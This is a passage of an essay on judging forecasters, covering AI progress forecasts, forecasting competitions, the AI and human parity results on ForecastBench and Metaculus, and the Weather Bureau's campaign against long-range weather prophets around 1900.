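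The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100. With that included, the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

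The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers' announcement of the panel, had presented answers to a question of this kind as if they were ordinary probabilities. The institute revised its report after readers objected.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

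On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have physically meaningful solutions. *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026) explains that OpenAI's AI agents found a case with no such solution, in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches until the equations break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) covers the dispute over credit that followed.

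The experts gave AI only a 10% chance of solving the problem by the end of 2027, and it did so in September 2026. The 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve no. As Dan Mayland explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, and its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof first published in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. Mayland had noticed the rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's figure, and 80% for 2040.

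The experts' 10% forecast will earn an excellent squared error of 0.01. If the question had asked whether AI would produce a correct proof by the end of 2027, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. Nobody can convert one score into the other, because some panelists were forecasting whether AI would find a proof and others how long the Clay institute would take to recognize it.

Their written reasons help to separate them. Several gave low numbers because of the two-year wait, and that reasoning has held up. Others argued that systems built on language models could not produce the deep new ideas such problems need, an argument OpenAI's proof has refuted. Optimists often relied on Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Its rival OpenAI produced the proof two months after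 that period ended. One sceptic cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025, 15 months before the proof, that AI was "very far away" from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems.

Other forecasters were hardly closer. In November 2025, isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38% with 230 forecasters. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035. That question requires an AI working independently and a paper in a refereed journal, so the criteria again explain some of the delay.

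### Who came closer, and on what

| Subject | Direction of the typical error | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low, with exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified | Experts, compared with superforecasters |
| Advanced mathematics | Far too low | Experts, compared with superforecasters, on the Olympiad |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low | The authors of *AI 2027*, compared with the AI Digest's median |
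| Public concern about AI | Too high | "No change", compared with the AI Digest's median |
| Climate technology | Too high | Superforecasters, compared with experts |

The comparisons are uneven. Only the XPT and LEAP put the same questions to experts and superforecasters at the same time. *AI 2027* was written a few months after the AI Digest's respondents answered, and its revenue forecast was for OpenAI alone.

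Even so, forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI models would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them, and to overestimate how strongly voters and governments would respond. Aschenbrenner's forecasts erred in the same directions. A forecaster tested only on benchmarks has not shown that they can predict a law or a protest, and the scores so far suggest that forecasts of AI capabilities should be adjusted upward and forecasts of political response downward.

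It is harder to judge how much to correct forecasts of AI's abilities. Superforecasters and most academics underestimated progress, by a lot in 2022 and by less since. *AI 2027* overestimated it for most of 2025 and 2026, and Todd found that company leaders overestimated it slightly over much the same period. Actual progress therefore fell between the two groups' forecasts, usually closer to the optimists'. Someone who assumed that every forecast was too low would have been wrong about SWE-bench Verified and about most of the scenario's first year. If METR's estimate of AI's contribution to research is right, though, even the optimists' forecasts were too low by November 2026.

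Short-term scores have not yet shown whose long-term views to trust. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's AI test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades for roughly that reason. LEAP's organisers plan to look at what the panelists who do best on the early questions believe about the later ones. This comparison will be more informative once the panel has many resolved questions that do not all depend on how fast AI improves.

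## Running a shared test that outsiders trust

The AI Digest's survey, the XPT and LEAP wrote their own questions, recruited their own panels and published the scores themselves. They did this openly, but a sceptic with a rival method could not enter it. A shared test lets outsiders enter and holds everyone to rules that the organisers publish before any result comes in.

The organisers choose the questions, so that no entrant can answer only the easy ones. They set one format for answers, because a single number can't be fairly compared with a range. They also set one deadline, so that latecomers can't use newer information. They announce the baseline and the scoring method in advance, and archive every submission, including those from entrants who later drop out. The organisers should have no stake in the result, a condition that few shared tests have fully met.

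### The M competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, two researchers at a French business school, presented a comparison of forecasting methods to the Royal Statistical Society in London. In their paper, *Accuracy of Forecasting*, they treated accurate prediction of future events as the ultimate test of a forecast. They took 111 series of real data, applied each method to the earlier part of each series and checked its forecasts against the rest.

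Simple methods did best. One of them, exponential smoothing, forecasts from an average of past values weighted toward recent ones. It beat the ARIMA models that the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins had made standard. ARIMA models relate each value to earlier values and earlier errors, and an analyst has to work out the right form for every series.

Many of the statisticians present did not believe it. According to R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Maurice Priestley believed that every series has a true model that can be discovered. On that view, an analyst who finds the model cannot lose to a rule of thumb. Jenkins had said of an earlier comparison that "model building is best done by the human brain". Another discussant, Chris Chatfield, suspected that the authors were just not very good at the Box–Jenkins method, an objection that was hard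 to answer because the same two people had run every method.

Makridakis responded by letting other people run the methods. In the first M competition (M for Makridakis), published in 1982, experts forecast 1,001 series, each using the method they knew best. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count it as the first true forecasting competition because participants submitted their own forecasts. Complex methods were again generally no more accurate than simple ones. Averaging several methods usually beat the individual methods, and the ranking changed with the error measure and the lead time. The Box–Jenkins expert needed more than an hour per series and covered only 111. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that the simple methods beat ARIMA in the second competition too.

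The competitors also wrote the 1982 paper, and many had a stake in a particular method. They struggled to agree on what the results meant, so the paper offered little interpretation. But nobody could any longer blame the result on two people's lack of skill.

The fourth competition, in 2018, covered 100,000 series and 61 methods. Slawek Smyl of Uber won by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network. His method was nearly 10% more accurate than the main benchmark, an average of three simple methods. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations. The six entries that used machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark, and five of them did worse than a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. A complicated method's win in 2018, after such methods had done badly under the same format in 1979, is a good reason to trust the format.

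Hyndman (2019) writes in *A Brief History of Forecasting Competitions* that these contests are now so common that people forget how controversial they once were. Fildes lists competitions and benchmark methods in *Superforecasters of Tomorrow* among the basics every forecasting student must learn. He complains that many machine-learning researchers still propose new algorithms without knowing how hard exponential smoothing is to beat on business data.

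### Flu and COVID-19

In 2013 the CDC offered $75,000 to the team that best forecast the coming flu season. This became an annual contest called FluSight. Each week the CDC published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Teams then gave probabilities for seven quantities, nationally and for ten regions: the share in each of the next four weeks, the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the height of the peak. The CDC revises its figures for weeks afterwards, so the rules also specified which version would count.

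The scoring had a flaw that took several years to come to light. The CDC used the logarithm of the probability a team had placed on the right answer, which is a proper score, but it also gave credit for probability placed on neighbouring answers. Suppose a team believes flu will peak in week 5, 6 or 7, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. If it reports those chances and the peak comes in week 5, it gets credit for 70%, the sum of its probabilities for weeks 5 and 6. If it puts 100% on week 6, it gets full credit whichever of the three weeks is the peak. Johannes Bracher showed in *On the Multibin Logarithmic Score Used in the FluSight Competitions* (2019) that the rule therefore rewarded teams for overstating their confidence. The CDC stopped using it after the 2018–19 season.

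In *A Collaborative Multiyear, Multimodel Assessment of Seasonal Influenza Forecasting in the United States* (2019), Reich, Brooks and colleagues compared 22 models over seven flu seasons with a baseline drawn from the average of past seasons. More than half of the models consistently beat the baseline when forecasting one to three weeks ahead and when forecasting the timing and height of the peak. Teams made many of these forecasts after the fact, using only data available at the time, so the comparison depends partly on their good faith.

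The second paper, *Accuracy of Real-Time Multi-Model Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza in the U.S.*, describes a live test. Four teams combined 21 models into an ensemble, giving more weight to those that had done well before, and entered it in the CDC's contest for the severe 2017–18 season. The ensemble came second and, on average, beat each of its component models. It also beat the CDC's own ensemble, a simple average of all the entries.

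When COVID-19 arrived, modellers already had a format, and many of the same people started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Its forecasts of deaths followed a weekly routine:

1. By Monday evening, each team uploaded a file to a public repository. For each of the next four weeks, for the country and for every state, it gave 23 quantiles. A quantile is a number of deaths that the true figure has a stated chance of staying below.
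2. Software checked that the file followed the format.
3. The organisers combined the eligible files into an ensemble. For most of the period they used the median of the teams' figures at each quantile, so that one wild forecast could not drag the result far.
4. The CDC published the forecasts on its website.
5. Once the deaths were known, the organisers scored every forecast. Wide ranges cost points, and outcomes outside the range cost more.

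The baseline used the latest week's deaths as its central forecast for every later week and based its range on past weekly changes.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues evaluated 27 models in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (2022). A third did no better than a baseline that assumed next week would resemble this one. Individual models' accuracy varied a good deal between places and periods, while the ensemble, which combined the models' forecasts, was the most consistently accurate forecast of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Health officials could therefore use the ensemble instead of guessing which team would do best that month. These results cover only deaths, and the CDC later stopped publishing the hub's forecasts of cases.

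Nicholas Reich, who led the hub, also helped to build one of the competing models, so the organisers had a stake. But the submissions, outcomes and scoring code were all public, so a rival who suspected favouritism could have recalculated the ranking.

### How machine-learned weather models won acceptance

Weather services had exchanged scores under common international rules for decades before developers built models that forecast without physics equations. These models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. From 2020, a public benchmark called WeatherBench gave developers common data, test dates and scores.

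*Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), by Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared their model, GraphCast, with the best single forecast from ECMWF, the European weather centre, which many meteorologists regarded as the world's leading one. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. DeepMind was grading its own model, however. ECMWF's test of a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, carried more weight because ECMWF had the most reason to defend its existing method. Its staff ran Pangu-Weather under conditions close to daily operation and compared it with their own system. *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2024), by Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, reported comparable accuracy, although Pangu-Weather's maps were too smooth and it did poorly at predicting the strength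 of tropical storms.

ECMWF also put maps from outside models on its public website beside its own. It then built a machine-learned model, AIFS, and began running it operationally in February 2025 alongside the physics-based system. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. AIFS still starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that the physics-based system helps to produce.

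The smoothness matters because it improves some scores. If a model predicts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. Hazen raised the same problem about Finley's near misses. A model that spreads a weak storm over the whole area gets a smaller error, so training it to minimise squared error makes its forecasts blurrier.

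Machine-learned weather models are most clearly weak at forecasting record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2025), found that ECMWF's physics-based model beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third machine-learned model on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The machine-learned models made larger errors the further a record exceeded the previous one. Judging models only on days when a record fell can favor those that forecast extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. But the researchers also found that the machine-learned models forecast too few records overall, a result that doesn't depend on selecting days by their outcome.

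A model trained on past events may have no example of an unprecedented one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). When they removed the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data, it failed to forecast such hurricanes. It did better when the training data included equally strong storms from another ocean. An average score over ordinary days would not have revealed either result.

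### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast events of all kinds. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) gives two reasons for testing them on future events. Language models may have memorised the answers to an ordinary test, but they cannot have memorised outcomes that have not happened. Developers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' scores.

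Software collects new questions daily from nine sources. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and half are "dataset" questions that a program writes from templates, such as whether a share price will rise by a given date. Every system's score goes on a public leaderboard.

The human standard is still the 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024, although AI systems now answer other questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts are due from the forecaster's squared error. On the 57 market questions that have resolved from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, which gives them a skill against the market of 1 − 0.083/0.100,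 or about 0.17. Lower Brier scores are better, but on the published scale, the Brier Index, higher is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. In February, the median superforecaster on LEAP had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute warned that it had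 last polled superforecasters in 2024 and that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had been objecting to such comparisons for months. It clearly has a commercial interest, but readers can check each of its objections.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment highlighted panelists who thought that questions on weather, sports and financial data favoured AI. One panelist added that with so many systems entering, some system would eventually pass by luck. Results that spring gave this some support. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* recounts that in March four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. A month later three had slipped back.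 The same article stressed that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but that lead was gone by July.

The company also argues that the test understates what superforecasters can do. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but in 2024 they answered a large batch of questions once, under time pressure and mostly alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the human standard a "frozen" snapshot. This is the company's strongest argument, and no statistical adjustment can answer it. It would take a new contest to find out whether teams with time to update would still be ahead.

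Systems can also copy the market's price, which they are able to see. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores to measure how much the entrants had added. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market's price on the due date, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the 527 tests. This comparison is a little harsh because the price in the entrants' instructions was ten days older. But even against the older price, three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than a program that repeated it. The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. So copying explains how a mediocre system gets a respectable score, but not how the best system matched the superforecasters.

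Dominus also found that the published scale drifts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed. The index fell because newer questions were harder for the market, so someone comparing the two figures would think the superforecasters had got worse. Dominus could discover this only because the institute publishes its data and code.

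### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for humans and AI to forecast the same questions at the same time under the same rules. Metaculus runs a similar test. In spring 2026, by Metaculus' account, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered a random third of these questions and could discuss them with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

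Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the two teams on the remaining 99. Choosing and testing on separate questions means that a bot with a lucky run on the first set gets no help from it on the second. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

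If the bots forecast 60%, the professionals forecast 70%, and the event happened, the bots would score −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
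| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals have won every season, but their last two wins were too narrow to be much evidence of greater skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 93.5% chance that two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least as large as the summer's. Good Judgment's July article described Metaculus' professionals as leading "by a large margin", which had been true a year earlier.

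Even a real gap of the spring's size would be very hard to confirm. The spring results imply that the score on one question typically strays about 18 points from the average. By the usual standard of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a judge would need this many questions:

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 18.2 ÷ 1.25]² ≈ 1,660

Metaculus had 99. In the summer, professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings. A larger crowd of bots did not help either, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

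The bots had a small advantage in timing, because they forecast in the last hour and a half of the three days that professionals had to answer each question. Some bots also raised their scores without knowing more about the subject. When a question about a whole number, such as aircraft deliveries, allowed decimals, a bot could put all its probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. People had to draw their forecasts on a screen and could not easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a list of possible values.

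In the 2026 results from both ForecastBench and Metaculus, the best AI systems and the best people are thus too close to separate on short-term questions. Contests with tighter rules now support the same conclusion as the bots' high places in the open Metaculus Cup, which De Neufville rightly calls "more like exhibition results".

Those contests mix subjects, and skill at forecasting in general may not carry over to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI published its proof of one, the Navier–Stokes problem. He also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and they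 did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A good general score is therefore not enough to show that a person or an AI system can forecast AI well.

### A standing test for forecasts about AI

Forecasters of AI could have a standing test of their own, with new questions every quarter on benchmark scores, company revenue, laws and accidents. It should be open to people, models and teams of both. Entrants could exploit each design choice to look more skilled than they are.

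| Design choice | How someone could game it | A defence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The organiser picks subjects that suit a favoured group | Rival camps submit questions, and a random draw picks from the pool |
| Coverage | An entrant answers only the questions it feels sure of | A missing answer counts as a copy of the baseline and earns nothing |
| Format | A bot puts spikes of probability on whole numbers | The organiser lists the possible values in advance |
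| Deadline | An entrant waits and copies the others | All forecasts stay sealed until one closing time |
| Baseline | The organiser chooses a weak one, or an entrant copies a strong one | The organiser publishes several in advance and reports each entrant's margin over the best |
| Score | An entrant exploits a flawed rule, as FluSight teams could have | The organiser uses a proper score and tries to cheat it before launch |
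| Number of entries | A company enters twenty versions and advertises the best | One set of questions selects the company's entry, and another scores it |
| Archive | A losing entrant withdraws, or an anonymous one never comes forward | Nobody can withdraw, and the organiser names every entrant at the end |
| Organiser | The organiser enters its own model or writes a flattering headline | The organiser enters nothing and publishes the forecasts and code for others to rescore |

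Unlike weather forecasters, AI companies can change the outcomes being forecast. A company could delay a model until January, for example, and so determine whether any model reaches a benchmark score in December. Its staff should either not forecast on questions their employer can settle or be ranked separately. The organiser can also favour questions that no single company controls, such as the combined revenue of several companies.

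Someone has to pay for a fresh human panel each season, or the test will end up with a frozen standard like the one in 2024. Having ten professionals answer a random third of the questions, as at Metaculus, would keep the cost down. Top forecasters already use AI for research, so the panel would no longer be purely human, and the organiser should record which tools each member used.

The number of questions will limit what the test can show. AI questions tend to resolve together, and even Metaculus' varied questions cannot separate two closely matched teams. A test confined to AI could identify a forecaster who is badly wrong or who does no better than the trend, but it couldn't rank the ten best. The organiser should place forecasters in broad groups and report results on capability questions separately from those on political questions, because forecasters have typically erred in opposite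 directions on the two.

Quarterly questions also leave out the long-range predictions that matter most to AI forecasters. Each entrant could file these in the same archive, on the same day and in the same format, and file them again every year. They would not be scored until they fell due, but readers could see who had changed their minds and compare the predictions with each entrant's scores on this year's questions, as LEAP's organisers plan to do for their panel.

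## Excluding false experts

Anyone can enter a shared test, and the scores separate good forecasters from bad. The US Weather Bureau had no such test in the 1890s, when its officials decided for themselves who counted as a real forecaster and tried to drive the others out of business.

### The prophets and their customers

The rivals were private forecasters known as "weather prophets" or "long-rangers". Pietruska's *A Tornado is Coming!* describes how they predicted the weather a month, a season or a year ahead in almanacs and newspapers. The popular Hagerstown Almanac, published every year since 1794, based its forecasts on the hour when the moon entered each quarter. In summer, a change between midnight and 2 a.m. meant fair weather, and one between noon and 2 p.m. meant a lot of rain.

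F. J. Walz, the Bureau's forecaster in Louisville, explained in Popular Science Monthly in October 1905 why such methods seemed to work. The moon enters a new quarter about once a week, and in the middle latitudes the weather changes once or twice a week, so the two often coincide. A weather change on a random day has about a 3 in 7.4 chance, or 41%, of falling within a day of a new quarter. Someone who counts the matches and overlooks the misses will soon believe that the moon affects the weather.

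Other weather prophets based their forecasts on the planets. A theorist named Tice averaged weather records until he found a cycle of 11.83 years, close to the 11.86 years Jupiter takes to orbit the sun. He concluded that Jupiter was the main cause of sunspots, and that sunspots in turn affected the weather on earth. But sunspots peak about every 11.11 years, so they would be completely out of step with Jupiter after several cycles.

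The Reverend Irl Hicks, whose forecasts appeared in a paper called *Word and Works*, relied on the moon, Venus and Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that astronomers had once suspected of orbiting close to the sun. By Walz's summary, his forecast for January 1904 put storms, rain, snow or unsettled weather on 23 of the month's 31 days and rarely gave a location. Walz pointed out that five to ten storms cross some part of the United States in any January, each lasting two to five days. Hicks could therefore forecast a storm somewhere in the country on most January days and be right repeatedly without any skill.

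Newspaper editors bought long-range forecasts because readers liked them. Pietruska (2009) argues in *Propheteering* that predictions gave people an illusion of control over the future whether or not they were accurate, and that customers wanted forecasts even as they scoffed at them. Andrew Seal notes in S-USIH's *Review of Looking Forward* (2018) that she suggests Samuel Benner, an Ohioan who sold long-range forecasts of commodity prices, owed his reputation more to his certainty than to his accuracy in any given year. A record of hits and misses would not have swayed such customers much.

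### The Bureau's campaign

In 1894 Congress made it a misdemeanour to pass off a weather forecast as the government's, with a penalty of a $500 fine or ninety days in prison. The offence survives in the U.S. Code's *False weather reports*, which still covers only forecasts falsely presented as official. The law therefore didn't apply to prophets who signed their own names, however bad their forecasts were. The Weather Bureau mostly used it against pranks, scams and advertisements that borrowed or altered official forecasts, and often failed to build a case even then. One frustrated official in Chicago complained that an offender had violated "the spirit but not the letter of the law".

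Willis Moore, who ran the Bureau from 1895 to 1913, therefore relied mainly on publicity. His staff investigated dozens of long-range forecasters. He denounced "charlatans" at a convention of weather men, and in *Letter warning against long-range weather forecasts* (Moore, 1904) he told the public that such forecasts were inaccurate and likely to do harm. The same year, under his direction, one of his meteorologists produced a 68-page bulletin, *Long-range weather forecasts* (Garriott, 1904), which reprinted a professor's refutation of Tice's theory from 1875. In July 1904 the *Monthly Weather Review*, the Bureau's journal, printed a list of "fake forecasters".

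The Bureau also gave away its own forecasts. Its observers across the country reported twice a day by telegraph. By mid-1901, rural postmen were delivering the latest forecast to nearly 42,000 farm families, according to Moore's annual reports, which Early Radio History reproduces. Two years later he reported that the number had fallen by 7,500 in a year, mainly because many postmen now set out before the forecast arrived.

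### Alton Elmer

Pietruska (2018) reconstructs the Bureau's dispute with Alton Elmer, who managed the Weather Forecast Company of St. Paul, Minnesota. Elmer offered newspaper editors a free trial, and by 1903 his forecasts appeared in the *St. Paul Dispatch*, whose editor called them the paper's most popular feature. He also sold to railways, shipping companies, farmers, manufacturers and outdoor amusement parks. He dismissed the government's forecasts as "stereotyped, perfunctory" and said a higher percentage of his own often came true. But his main selling point was that he forecast three days ahead, while the Bureau did not regularly go beyond 48 hours.

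He did not use the moon or the planets. For the evening edition of the *Dispatch*, he based his forecasts on the Bureau's own weather map, drawn that morning from its observers' telegrams. He also sold monthly forecasts, for which a morning's map was much less useful.

When Moore heard of Elmer in March 1904, he admitted being "at a loss to know how to defend the public" against long-range forecasters. In July Elmer's name appeared on the list of fakes. Cleveland Abbe, the government's head meteorologist, later apologised in print, calling Elmer "an honest long-range forecaster" who had contributed to meteorology and used the government's map responsibly, but had sometimes given in to the temptation to issue unscientific forecasts.

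Below the apology the journal printed a letter from Elmer, who now called long-range forecasting "humbuggery" and said that nobody could do it without guesswork, "i.e., lying". He blamed newspaper editors for wanting sensational predictions, and said he had gone into business for himself only because he was too old to join the Bureau. By the end of 1904 he had moved back to Massachusetts, where he worked as a drug salesman. The list may have driven away customers, but he could have had other reasons to leave.

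Abbe's apology was about Elmer's method and character. As far as Pietruska reports, nobody checked whether Elmer's forecasts came true more often than the government's, although both were in print and a clerk could have compared them using a few months of newspapers. Elmer regained his reputation after accepting the Bureau's view that long-range forecasting was impossible.

### What kept the prophets out

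Measured accuracy played little part in excluding false experts. Both sides talked about accuracy, but they had no common test, so each could quote whatever percentage it liked. Finley's 96.6% had already shown how little such a figure might mean. Walz made a point of condemning Hicks's forecasts whether or not they had matched real storms. He objected that the theory had no basis and that the wording was too loose to grade. Those are good reasons to ignore a forecast, but they did not apply to Elmer's forecasts for the next few days.

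The 1894 law protected the Bureau's name but did not stop rivals from trading under their own names. The Bureau's observing network collected better information than any weather prophet could, but the Bureau shared its map, which allowed a small company in St. Paul to compete with it.

The 48-hour limit mattered more. It kept the Bureau's own errors modest and let officials treat anyone who forecast further ahead as a fraud without checking the forecasts. But people who wanted to know next week's weather could ask only the prophets. The Bureau's ban on the word "tornado" similarly restricted its own forecasters.

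Free official forecasts may have done more than any of these to reduce demand for the prophets. In 1942 wartime censors took weather forecasts off the radio but left almanacs alone. Popular Science's *During WWII, the U.S. government censored the weather* recounts that the prophets the Bureau had worked hard to silence then came back. The law and the Bureau's objections to them had not changed, but the public could no longer get a better forecast for free. This is one episode in unusual conditions, but it suggests that customers had left the prophets because they had something better, not because they had become convinced the prophets were frauds.

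The Bureau itself soon did what it had condemned in others. Less than two years after the list of fakes, at a New York dinner in March (apparently 1906), Moore announced that the Bureau might soon issue forecasts for a whole month. According to the newspaper report *Weather Predictions*, he said the Bureau believed the "scientific basis" for long-range forecasting was within its grasp. He gave no results and admitted that the details were incomplete. The Bureau experimented with weekly forecasts from 1908 and issued them regularly from 1910. Two years of trials was more testing than most prophets could show, but the weekly forecasts, despite some successes, turned out to be about as inaccurate as the older methods.

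In the American Historical Association's *Past Futurework*, Pietruska argues that the prophets the government had tried to discredit helped shape its own forecasting. They had shown that the public wanted forecasts for more than two days ahead. Moore lost his job in 1913, after a congressional investigation into the Bureau's spending. A few years later he was using his credentials to sell long-range forecasts, without much success.

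### Boundary work

The Bureau was doing what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called boundary work in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had long looked for a rule that separates science from everything else, while Gieryn asked what scientists gain by drawing the line in public. By contrasting themselves with outsiders, scientists win intellectual authority and jobs, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Gieryn later examined disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* and found no stable criteria that always separated science from non-science.

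Much of the Bureau's campaign fits Gieryn's account. Elmer's label changed from fake to honest within months, for reasons unrelated to his accuracy. The Bureau called long-range forecasting quackery when private companies sold it, but said it had a scientific basis once Moore hoped to provide it. The campaign also served the Bureau's interests, because each prophet who lost a newspaper contract left more room for the official forecast. There is less evidence that the campaign protected the Bureau from politics. The Bureau was a government agency, and its scientific standing did not save Moore from Congress or from President Wilson, who dismissed him.

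Boundary work explains why people exclude certain forecasters, but it can't show that those forecasters deserved better. The Bureau had selfish reasons to call Hicks a fraud, but his forecasts did rely on Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Moving the boundary from 48 hours to a week did not validate a method based on the hour of the moon's quarter. The Bureau's mistake was to group Hicks, whose forecasts could hardly be checked at all, with Elmer, whose three-day forecasts started from measurements and could be checked within days.

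Critics who suspect AI companies or safety researchers of boundary work may be right about their motives, but that doesn't show whether their forecasts are accurate. Likewise, a researcher who calls a critic unqualified hasn't shown that the criticism is wrong.

### Gatekeeping in AI forecasting

AI forecasting has no equivalent of the Weather Bureau, but journalists, officials and conference organisers still have to choose whom to listen to. They could choose by credentials, past accuracy, institution or open scoring, but any of these rules would admit some false experts and exclude some real ones.

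| Who gets a hearing | Honest forecasters it wrongly excludes | Unreliable forecasters it admits |
|---|---|---|
| People who publish AI research | Careful outsiders, such as a writer who tracks trends and grades their own predictions | Researchers who know the field but answer questions about dates with a guess |
| People with a proven forecasting record, such as superforecasters | Specialists who have never entered a tournament | Good generalists whose skill does not carry over to AI |
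| Staff of AI companies and evaluators | Independent analysts, especially critics of those organisations | Insiders who gain from being believed, or whose evidence nobody else can see |
| Anyone who enters an open, scored test | People whose forecasts fall due in decades, or who can't disclose what they know | Lucky entrants, and entrants who copy the market |

Credentials are quick to check, and they show that someone understands the subject. But Elmer would have failed this test because of his age, and Moore would have passed it even while he was selling the kind of forecast he had spent years denouncing. AI researchers earn their credentials by building and studying AI systems. In 2022 they gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. A gatekeeper should ask a researcher how a training method works, but a conference paper is little evidence that its author can predict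 when AI will reach a milestone.

Past accuracy is better evidence of forecasting skill, provided that the record covers similar questions. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on other subjects, and in the 2022 tournament they did worse than the experts on AI. A rule that admitted only superforecasters would have excluded the more accurate group. Requiring a record on AI questions would reduce this problem, but hardly anyone would qualify, and nobody would qualify on questions about the distant future.

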